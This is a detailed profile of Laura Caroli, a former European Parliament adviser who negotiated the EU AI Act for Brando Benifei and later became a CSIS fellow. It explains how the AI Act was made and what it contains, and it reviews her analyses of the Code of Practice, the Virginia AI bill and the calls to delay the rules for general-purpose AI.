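# Laura Caroli: from the European Parliament's AI Act negotiations to CSIS and back to Brussels

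## Education, first posts and the job of a parliamentary adviser

Laura Caroli is an Italian policy specialist who helped write the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. For ten years from 2014, she worked at the European Parliament for Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the law, and handled the staff-level negotiations for him. She then became a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She has since left CSIS and moved back to Brussels.

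Some public profiles still give her old CSIS title, including Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli*, the contributor page of an online magazine, and IAPP's *Laura Caroli*, a speaker page of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. CSIS now lists her as "Former Senior Fellow", even on the page for an event she hosted while she held the post, CSIS's *The Future of Transatlantic Digital Collaboration with EU Commissioner Michael McGrath* (2025). In *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*, Bracy, the IAPP's editorial director, interviews her about proposals that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 and describes her as a former fellow who had recently returned to Brussels.

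### Trieste and Rome

Caroli holds a doctorate in geopolitics from the University of Trieste in Italy. Her published biographies do not give the title, subject or year of her thesis. Before 2014, she worked at a think tank in Rome and at the Italian Parliament, but the order of these jobs, how long she held them and her positions are not public.

The think tank was Italianieuropei, a non-profit foundation whose name means roughly "European Italians". Massimo D'Alema founded it in 1998, the year he became Italy's prime minister, and still heads it. According to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Fondazione Italianieuropei*, it aims to promote a Europe-minded political culture and to bring forward new leaders in politics, business, public administration and culture. Its roots are on the centre-left. D'Alema led the Democrats of the Left, one of the parties that merged in 2007 to form today's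 Democratic Party.

Caroli's post at the Italian Parliament is harder to identify. Tech Policy Press places it at the "Intelligence Foresight Committee", while AI Data Analytics Network's *Laura Caroli*, a conference speaker page, mentions only "the Italian Parliament". "Foresight" could be a slip for "oversight", and the most likely candidate is the Parliamentary Committee for the Security of the Republic (Copasir), through which members of both chambers oversee the intelligence agencies. D'Alema chaired Copasir from January 2010 to March 2013, which is a circumstantial link. But no biography of Caroli names Copasir or gives dates that would allow a check, so the identification is plausible but unconfirmed.

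As far as it is documented, her background appears to be in foreign policy and security rather than law or computer science. It fits some of her later work in Brussels, but not the work that made her known.

### Brando Benifei and his office

Benifei comes from La Spezia, on the Ligurian coast, and was 28 when he won a seat in the European Parliament in 2014. He belongs to the Italian Democratic Party and sits in Parliament with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group. Like D'Alema, he was a member of the Democrats of the Left before it merged into the Democratic Party. How Caroli came to work for him is not public.

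She stayed through his first two terms. Between them, her biographies list the internal market (the EU's rules for trade in goods and services across its member states), consumer protection, digital policy and AI, foreign affairs, defence and human rights as her fields. Tech Policy Press and AI Data Analytics Network have the fullest versions. An earlier version of IAPP's *Laura Caroli*, from when she still worked for Benifei, has a shorter, similar list. None of them includes dates for these subjects. Judging by Benifei's committee seats, AI probably became a large part of her job only in the second half of the decade. He sat on the committee for employment and social affairs in his first term, moved to the internal market committee in 2019 and joined a special committee on AI in 2020.

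By then Benifei had some standing of his own. IAPP's *Brando Benifei*, a profile from his second term, lists him as head of the Democratic Party's delegation in the European Parliament and as "shadow rapporteur" on the special committee, where he followed its report for his group. The AI Act followed. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, an Italian article about how the law came about, Benifei (2025) writes that the idea of binding rules came from a political conviction that they should reaffirm a European model of government based on fundamental rights, legal certainty and democratic transparency, as well as regulate a new technology. Advising a member who sees the law this way involves political work as well as drafting.

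Benifei kept his seat in 2024 and is now in his third term. AI Week's conference profile, *Brando Benifei*, describes him as S&D coordinator on the international trade committee and chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. The agenda of a European Parliament meeting with national parliaments also lists him as co-chair of the working group on the AI Act, alongside Michael McNamara, an Irish member. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed him for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on claims for harm caused by AI systems.

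### How an EU law is made

Three institutions make most EU laws. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect every five years, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text.

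In Parliament, a bill goes first to a committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur to lead the work on it. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate for them. The rapporteur writes a draft report, which is essentially a list of changes to the Commission's text. Other members propose their own changes, often hundreds, and the rapporteur and the shadows try to combine these into compromises that can win a majority. The committee then votes on the result. Parliament has a negotiating position once the full Parliament has endorsed that result or let the committee's decision to open talks stand.

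Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act, and each supplied a rapporteur. Benifei came from the committee for the internal market and consumer protection, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, came from the committee for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. As co-rapporteurs, they had equal standing.

Meanwhile, the Council works out its own position. National officials go through the text article by article in a working party, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU take up what the officials cannot resolve. Ministers usually adopt the outcome. The government holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, then negotiates for all 27 member states.

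The two sides could now send drafts back and forth through as many as three readings, but they nearly always negotiate in trilogues instead. These are closed meetings where Parliament's rapporteur, the Council presidency and the Commission try to agree on a single text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, and a trilogue cannot pass a law. Any deal is provisional until it wins a majority in Parliament and, in the Council, the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive, the other main type of EU law, requires each national parliament to write its own version.

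### What an adviser does, and what only the member can decide

Members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants. Those who work in Brussels have contracts with Parliament that end no later than the parliamentary term. They are neither elected nor permanent civil servants, and their authority comes entirely from the member they work for.

When the member leads on a bill, the adviser's work starts long before any trilogue. She reads the proposal, meets companies, campaign groups, academics and officials who want it changed, and drafts the amendments that the member will sign. She then negotiates at technical level with the shadow rapporteurs' staff to find wording that their members might accept. In those meetings, knowing what another political group can accept matters about as much as knowing the law.

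Once trilogues begin, officials from the Council presidency and the Commission join the technical meetings. The working document is a table with four columns. The first three show the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position, row by row, and the fourth is for the compromise, which staff fill in where they can. Negotiators commonly mark the rows in traffic-light colours: green for wording the technical teams have settled, yellow for rows that need more work or a check, and red for those they must leave to the politicians.

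This level carries weight because the AI Act is too long for politicians who meet for an evening every few weeks to argue over line by line. It has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The politicians negotiate the red rows and rely largely on what their staff have agreed for the rest. Much of a law's effect depends on those other rows, which can determine which products a definition covers or whether a duty falls on the company that builds a system or the one that uses it.

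Only members, not their advisers, can table amendments and vote on them, in committee and in the full chamber. In a trilogue, the rapporteur speaks for Parliament and decides with the shadow rapporteurs whether to give up one demand to secure another. If Parliament wants to ban a practice and the governments want an exception for the police, advisers can draft several versions of the exception and work out what each would allow, but the member decides whether to accept any exception at all. The member must in turn keep to Parliament's mandate and find a majority for the outcome. Even a row marked green, as agreed, is provisional until the politicians have approved the whole package.

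Sources describe Caroli's own role differently. *Inside the AI Act*, a podcast page from the Irish law firm William Fry, calls her "co‑rapporteur on the EU AI Act", which is wrong because only elected members can be rapporteurs. *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*, the IAPP's page for an earlier interview, calls her "lead technical negotiator", which places her at the right level. Tech Policy Press says she "co-led" the negotiations at technical level. This is probably the most exact description, because the law had two co-rapporteurs and both their offices did this work. People tend to supply such biographies themselves. There is no reason to doubt this one, but it is evidence only of the position she held, not of which provisions she shaped.

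### What the AI Act contains

The law that came out of these talks regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk, and most AI systems fall into the lowest, where the law adds few or no requirements.

At the top are nine banned uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment), untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, was added later, and the Commission says it will apply from December 2026.

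The next category is high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to the law's main safety duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because of the decision it informs, as with software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank refuse a loan. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the rules before putting it on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, have fewer duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, has postponed all these rules for high-risk systems.

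Transparency duties apply to systems whose main danger is that people may not realise they are dealing with AI. These duties start on 2 August 2026. According to *Inside the AI Act* (2026), another podcast page from the law firm William Fry, providers and deployers must tell people when they are interacting with AI, label deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form.

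The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models because its use-based scheme does not suit a model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters. All GPAI providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all GPAI providers, which can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

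## Negotiating the AI Act for Brando Benifei, 2021 to 2024

### The proposal and Parliament's mandate

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It modelled the proposal on product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a toy or a lift meets EU requirements before selling it. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists four practices that the original text banned: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The main safety duties applied to high-risk systems, as they do in the final law.

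Parliament then spent seven months deciding which committee should handle the bill. According to the Council of the EU's progress report for member states' ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the internal market committee had nominated Benifei by November 2021, but the choice of committee was still open. On 1 December the leaders of the political groups split the lead between that committee and the civil liberties committee, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported, and Tudorache became the second rapporteur. The committees held their first joint meeting on the bill on 25 January 2022, which Parliament announced in the press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The co-rapporteurs' 161-page draft report followed on 20 April.

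The national governments reached a position sooner. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, gathered written comments from 18 governments on the first 29 articles and drafted a partial compromise that November. The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022. According to the October 2023 edition of the European Parliament's online chronology, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the governments narrowed the definition of AI, extended the ban on social scoring to companies, and excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law, among other changes.

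Parliament's political groups reached agreement on 27 April 2023, after several postponements of the committee vote, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. The two committees approved the result on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Parliament. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Tudorache then asked for the bill to go back to the committees for talks with the Council, according to the minutes. This kept the first reading open so that Parliament could later adopt whatever text the negotiators agreed.

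Two weeks before the plenary vote, Caroli was a panellist in IAPP's live broadcast *The EU AI Act* (2023), which covered how Parliament's version differed from the proposal and what to expect from the trilogues.

### The trilogues and the final votes

The first trilogue took place on the evening of the plenary vote, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. It was probably a formality, because a week later Benifei said the first political negotiations would take place on 18 July, as Agence Europe reported. More rounds followed in September and October. Before the 24 October session, Tudorache named three open disputes in an interview with Fleming-Jones (2023) for *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*: foundation models (large models that other companies can adapt to many uses), governance, and the exemptions governments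 wanted for law enforcement.

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled foundation models when they broke off after 22 hours. They reached a provisional agreement on Friday 8 December according to Parliament's press release, and on 9 December according to the later edition of Parliament's chronology. The talks probably ended around midnight. Agence Europe put their total length at 37 hours.

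The deal still needed approval from the member states and Parliament. The member states' ambassadors approved it at the start of February 2024, after some doubt about France and Germany (Clark, 2024, *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*). Parliament's two committees voted in favour on 13 February by 71 to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release that day. The full Parliament approved the law on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its release on the plenary vote. (Parliament's chronology misprints the year as 2023.) The Council gave its final approval on 21 May, the EU published the law on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

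The law received 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than in June 2023, while abstentions fell by almost half. Benifei and Tudorache had kept their majority despite what they had conceded to the governments.

### Biometric identification and fundamental rights

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. "Real-time" systems work on live footage and "post" systems on recordings. The Commission wanted to ban live use by police except in limited cases. The Slovenian compromise of 2021 added to the purposes for which police could use live identification and let others use it on their behalf. In June 2023, Parliament backed a complete ban on live use. Its position would have allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval.

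The deal allows police to use live identification to search for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, and to find people suspected of certain listed crimes. Each use needs prior authorisation and limits on time and place. Parliament's descriptions of the safeguards became weaker between the deal and the final vote. In December it said that a judge would have to authorise live use and that police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. By March it said that live use needed "judicial or administrative authorisation" and that searches of recordings had to be linked to "a criminal offence".

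Benifei later wrote that Parliament firmly rejected the governments' requests for broad exceptions and treated the bans as a minimum it would not go below. This overstates Parliament's firmness, since the outcome on live identification is much closer to the Commission's proposal than to the position Parliament had voted for.

Parliament did better on the rest of the list, though the bans were often narrower than it had wanted. It won a ban on untargeted scraping of facial images. It had wanted to ban emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools. It had also wanted to ban predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The law bans it only when a prediction rests solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics.

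Parliament also demanded a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer works out whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before using it. The Commission's proposal did not include one. Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry one out and to consult the competent authority and affected groups. Article 27 of the final law covers fewer deployers, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must notify the authority of the result but do not have to consult it first. The duty is still unusual for a law based on product safety, because such laws normally place very few duties on a product's user.

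Parliament wanted the AI Office to be a new EU body. The governments accepted the office, but it became part of the Commission. Benifei calls this outcome a first step towards properly integrated governance.

### How rules for general-purpose AI entered the law

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. It classified systems by their "intended purpose", the use for which a provider puts them on the market, and a general-purpose model does not have one. Madiega recounts that an industry group, the European Enterprises Alliance, complained early on that companies offering general-purpose tools could not tell what they would be responsible for if a customer used one for a high-risk purpose.

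A first answer, in Slovenia's compromise text of November 2021, was that whoever gave a general-purpose system a specific purpose and put it on the market for that purpose would count as its provider. A software company that built a tool for ranking job applicants on someone else's model would therefore carry the provider's duties. The Council kept provisions on general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

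Parliament was still working on its own position, and the new systems changed it. According to Agence Europe, they led the rapporteurs to take up general-purpose AI, and some members would have preferred a separate law on the subject. Under the committees' text of May 2023, every provider of a foundation model would have to assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models such as GPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

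In the autumn, Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council moved towards a tiered system, with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. The talks stalled on 10 November. Bareis (2023) writes that Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of foundation models. According to Benifei, the Council feared that duties on model developers would hurt European companies. Bareis places the breakdown in the trilogue, but Parliament's chronology lists no trilogue in November, so it probably happened at a preparatory meeting. Less than four weeks later, the negotiators settled the issue in the first 22 hours of the final round.

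According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the law kept the two tiers and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", defined in Article 3(63). Article 53 sets basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content, some of which do not apply to open-source models. Article 55 sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, whose evaluation must include simulated attacks.

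A third provision, Article 51, determines which models fall under Article 55. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations counts single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's total as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable values in the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and be above it.

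Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, so the law lets a provider argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

In its press release on the deal, Parliament credits its own negotiators with the stricter tier, and the duties on model developers largely come from its 2023 text. But Parliament had wanted all providers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, and the final law requires this only of providers whose models pose systemic risk. The final law also omits the duty to register every model. Article 25 keeps the Slovenian idea that a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

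### Caroli's part in the talks

Parliament's press releases and minutes name the politicians who negotiated the law but not their staff, and Benifei's own account does not mention Caroli. According to IAPP's profile from her time in Parliament, she led the technical negotiations rather than co-leading them.

The two descriptions are compatible because Caroli led the technical negotiation for Benifei and co-led it for Parliament. AI Data Analytics Network specifies that she led the technical talks on Benifei's behalf, and Tudorache had senior staff of his own. His head of cabinet, Dan Nechita, later discussed the last 36 hours of negotiation on *The Exciting Moments of Final Approval of the AI Act*, an episode of the law firm DLA Piper's podcast Diritto al Digitale. The law firm Fieldfisher's July 2024 podcast page, *EU AI Act is published and enters into force*, gives a more modest but also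 correct description, calling her the "MEP Assistant" who negotiated the text for Parliament.

None of these sources credits Caroli with a particular clause, and she does not claim one in her 2024 article about the law, where she refers to the negotiators as "we".

### Her assessment of the law in 2024

Caroli has talked about the negotiations on several podcasts. The first after the deal was the IAPP's, released on 1 May 2024. It covered the obstacles the negotiators had faced, how the law differs from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main privacy law), the rights it gives individuals, and how to keep such a law from going out of date. In September 2024 she was a guest on *Inside the EU AI Act*, from DLA Piper's podcast Diritto al Digitale, which covered topics including pressure from interest groups and the provisions businesses would find hardest to follow. She also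 appeared in William Fry's episode on how the EU negotiated the law, which came out in March 2026.

The published descriptions of these episodes list topics but do not quote her answers. She gave her views in *Will the EU AI Act work*, an article she wrote for the IAPP in spring 2024, after Parliament had approved the law but before the EU published it. The article covers three of the four subjects of the IAPP podcast and compares the AI Act with two older kinds of EU law, product safety rules and the GDPR.

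Caroli starts with the objection that AI is too powerful and complex to regulate like a product. Defenders of fundamental rights, for example, say that a system deciding whether someone gets refugee status is nothing like a piece of machinery. She partly agrees ("AI is not a toaster or a washing machine") but thinks the negotiators dealt with the problem. Product safety law puts most duties on the manufacturer, fewer on importers and distributors, and almost none on the user. But the AI Act also makes deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights, which she attributes partly to Parliament's insistence. It also gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of a decision made by an AI system. The Commission had left such rights out because it thought consumer law already offered adequate remedies. Caroli calls the result a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights law.

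The other version of the objection is that AI changes too quickly for fixed product rules. She answers that the Commission can update most of the annexes and the criteria for systemic risk, and that the articles set only general requirements. Technical standards, which industry largely writes, fill in the details. More detailed articles would have become outdated sooner and left courts less room to interpret them. She argues that the Act could not have been more flexible either, because the Commission cannot rewrite essential parts of a law, such as its definitions and bans, on its own under EU law. If those needed changing, a short amending law could do it.

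Part of this has proved correct. The EU added a ninth ban through an amendment that took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Her confidence in standards looks less justified, because the standards were late and the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties that depend on them.

Caroli compares enforcement of the AI Act with that of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the lead authority in a cross-border case is the one in the country where the company is established. Many large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many cases. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority of the country where the infringement takes place can act, which should spread the work across member states. This applies only to AI systems, because the AI Office alone enforces the rules for GPAI models. Caroli says that market surveillance works quite well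 for other products but gives no evidence. Her main worry is that inspectors trained to check products may not know how to judge an AI system's effect on people's rights. Ideally, she would have one coordinating authority in each country that combines the skills of product inspectors and data protection officials.

Caroli rejects some criticisms of the law, but she has a more serious one, that its reliance on intended purpose could make most of it impossible to implement. Few AI systems have just one narrow use, so a provider can easily say that its product is meant for something the law does not list as high-risk. Much of the responsibility then falls on deployers who do not follow the instructions exactly. For example, under Article 25, an employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot sold as a writing assistant could end up with the provider's duties for a system it did not build and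 may not be able to inspect.

She traces the flaw to the product safety model, which the Commission chose before Parliament began its work. She also wonders whether it would have been better to regulate how companies and public authorities manage AI across their whole organisation, instead of making them comply separately for every high-risk system.

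## Leaving Parliament and working at CSIS, 2024 to 2025

### The move to Washington

Caroli left Parliament between May and September 2024. IAPP (2024) still introduced her as Benifei's adviser in the podcast interview of 1 May. For a conference on 18 September, AI Data Analytics Network listed her as a "Former Policy Advisor", though its biography of her was still in the present tense. She most likely left in July, when the parliamentary term ended and assistants' contracts expired. Benifei had won re-election and could have hired her again, but she does not appear to have explained publicly why she left.

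CSIS does not appear to have announced her appointment either. Her earliest known work there dates from the second half of November 2024.

CSIS is a bipartisan, non-profit research organisation that works on foreign policy and national security. According to CSIS (2023), its Wadhwani AI Center opened in April 2023 with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. CSIS's *Launch Event* (2023) credits the gift to his foundation instead.

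Much of the work on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page concerns chips, defence and American competition with China. Caroli wrote mainly about European regulation and international talks on AI. According to IAPP, she also spoke at two of its conferences in 2025, about the next steps for the AI Act, the security of foundation models, and AI agents.

### The first draft of the Code of Practice

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024. In CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Caroli explains why the EU needed the Code. For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, and it presumes that companies following them comply with the law. Such standards take much longer to write than the 12 months available before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began. Few companies knew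 how to manage the most powerful models, and there was little settled practice to standardise. Parliament and the governments therefore chose a quicker and looser process, in which model providers, other companies, independent experts and civil society would work out the details together. Caroli expected the Code to serve only until standards could replace it.

About 1,000 participants attended the opening session in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4 percent were model providers. The AI Office divided the work among four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. It also set up a workshop where providers could tell it directly what they thought was feasible. Caroli suspected that the frank conversations would happen there and make the four groups "potentially less relevant".

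Under the draft, providers of models with systemic risk would write a framework for managing risk and a report on their risk assessments and safeguards. The draft also proposed grading risks by severity, with at least one level that would be intolerable without safeguards. Caroli considered these grades essential. Aviation and energy have measurable and widely accepted limits for intolerable risk, but frontier AI does not, and the draft left open where to set them. She also writes that there was still no clear way for a provider to monitor an open-weight model after release, since anyone can download and run it, a problem the AI Act's negotiators had known about.

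She thought the draft was balanced, and predicted that civil society would call for stricter rules while providers would complain of unworkable burdens and a threat to trade secrets. The dispute developed that way. She also expected the standards bodies to finish the high-risk standards by April 2025, but that August they were still reporting to the Commission on their progress.

### Explaining European law in Washington

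In February 2025 Caroli analysed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that began in Britain with a summit on AI safety. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, she describes a shift in focus from risk to investment and adoption. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusion and the environment, while a British spokesperson said it was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security.

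Caroli observed that President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the Paris summit, described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. He left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the Commission's policy since 2020 and to the law she had negotiated. Safety researchers still met at side events, "far from the center stage". Many companies had kept a promise from the previous summit, in Seoul, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but none presented its framework in Paris.

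At the same summit, US Vice President JD Vance attacked the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Caroli then invited two European politicians to answer such criticism. Her guest on 26 February was Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Digital Services Act. In CSIS's transcript of the event, *EU’s Perspective on Digital Regulations* (2025), Schaldemose explained that the act does not determine what people may say. For instance, denying the Holocaust is illegal in Germany but not in Denmark, so a platform that receives a complaint must remove such a post only in Germany. Caroli's second guest, on 13 March, was Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, who also rejected the charge of censorship.

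The interviews were friendly. Caroli often restated her guests' answers in simpler terms, and she told Schaldemose that the Europe she had described did not look like "a monster". The interviews are useful explanations of EU law, but Caroli did little to test it. She pressed McGrath harder, asking why the Commission had chosen the Paris summit as the moment to announce that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. According to the CSIS transcript, McGrath replied that the Commission's annual work programme had determined the date and that the proposal had no realistic prospect of agreement, mainly because of opposition among governments. Caroli pointed out that views in Parliament were "very mixed".

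### Virginia's bill and the AI Act

In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor of Virginia, vetoed House Bill 2094, which would have been the second broad state law on AI in the United States, after Colorado's. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had objected that the bill built on Europe's "failed regulatory model". Caroli compared the bill with the European model in CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, listing five similarities and five differences.

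She found that HB 2094 did borrow from the AI Act. It used the same four tests to decide when a system is not high-risk, such as when it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content were so close to the Act's that she thinks the drafters "cribbed" them. The bill and the Act also both impose new duties on a company that substantially modifies someone else's system, and both presume that a company complies if it follows recognised standards. Their definitions of AI look alike because both come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But the Virginia bill left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness, and this omission could have brought decades-old software under the bill.

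The differences are larger, as her figures show.

| | HB 2094 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 6,000 words | Almost 90,000 words |
| High-risk uses | Nine | More than 40, plus 20 types of regulated product |
| Duties of the company that builds the system | Two | Ten, plus nine requirements for each system |
| Duties of the organisation that uses it | Three | Four |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | National market surveillance authorities |
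| Fines | $1,000 to $10,000 for an intentional violation | Up to €15 million for breaches of high-risk duties |

The AI Act requires each high-risk system to meet technical requirements, whereas HB 2094 would have imposed duties only on the companies themselves. The bill also exempted 19 kinds of system, including video games and antivirus software, and contained exceptions that Caroli thought were broad enough to become loopholes.

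She concluded that HB 2094 was not an American AI Act and that much of what it borrowed favoured business. Miller (2025), in *Concerns over 'Americanized' versions of EU AI law overblown, EU's Caroli says*, quotes her making the same point about other states' bills: "No, it's really not the case."

Her evidence on how much the two laws demand is strong, but it is weaker against critics who object to the risk-based model itself, because she accepts that both laws sort uses of AI by risk and put their main duties on the high-risk ones. She also blames the veto partly on Virginia's "Republican majority", but Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature at the time.

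Caroli's main criticism of the bill was that it required more of users than of developers. She recalled that large technology companies had wanted the same during the AI Act negotiations, arguing that users know best how a system will affect people. Some human rights groups and centre-left negotiators had sympathised, and that discussion led to the fundamental rights impact assessment. She thought Virginia had gone too far, and asked readers to imagine a public school trying to apply a highly technical, fifty-page management standard. She advised other states to adopt the whole OECD definition and make compliance simpler for users.

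### The campaign to delay the rules for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the GPAI duties began, but the deadline passed without a final text. The drafters were under pressure from politicians who wanted to keep the rules strong and from some European companies that wanted more time. In March, Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that politicians who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken it to satisfy American companies and the Trump administration. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and argued that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in a workable form. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked the EU for a two-year pause on the duties for both GPAI models and high-risk systems.

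A week later, Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered both letters in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Risto Uuk heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The article discloses that the institute had taken part in drafting the Code.

Their central argument is that a late Code did not mean missing rules. Providers' duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. The Code is only one way of meeting them. Nor was the date a surprise, because companies had known since the law's publication that the duties would start on 2 August 2025. (Caroli and Uuk put publication in June 2024, but it was 12 July.)

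Caroli and Uuk add that only the handful of companies whose models pose systemic risk face the strictest duties. Transcend, a privacy software company, similarly writes in its summary of an interview with Caroli that the strictest rules are not mainly aimed at 95 percent of major companies, but gives no source for the figure. Many of the companies facing the strictest duties had already accepted comparable commitments in Seoul and published safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched good practice. Caroli and Uuk thought companies had more to do on transparency and copyright, but that any provider could manage it.

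They also expected enforcement to start gently. The AI Office would give companies that signed the Code time to put it into practice. It would ask the others how they complied and open an investigation only if that dialogue failed, and fines could not begin for another year. They thought a delay would penalize companies that had prepared on time and increase legal uncertainty.

The article is sharper in tone than Caroli's work for CSIS. She and Uuk accuse parts of industry of "propaganda" and single out Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who signed the letter of 3 July three months after saying that regulation was not Europe's problem. They also complain that model providers had their own workshops during the drafting while civil society had none, which Caroli had worried about in November.

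The founders nevertheless had a point. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough, and Caroli had written in November that the law set only "very high-level requirements" for GPAI models, which the Code would spell out. A company could therefore know its duties for a year without knowing what the AI Office would accept as compliance. The year without fines answers this problem better than the claim that the rules were already clear. The article also contains little about high-risk systems, although the chief executives had asked for a pause for these too and the missing standards were a serious obstacle.

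### The Code in force

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, hours after the article appeared. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to collect only lawfully accessible material from the web and to respect rights holders who have opted out. The safety and security chapter, the longest, contains ten commitments on systemic risk, including the framework that Caroli had read about in the first draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, complained that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

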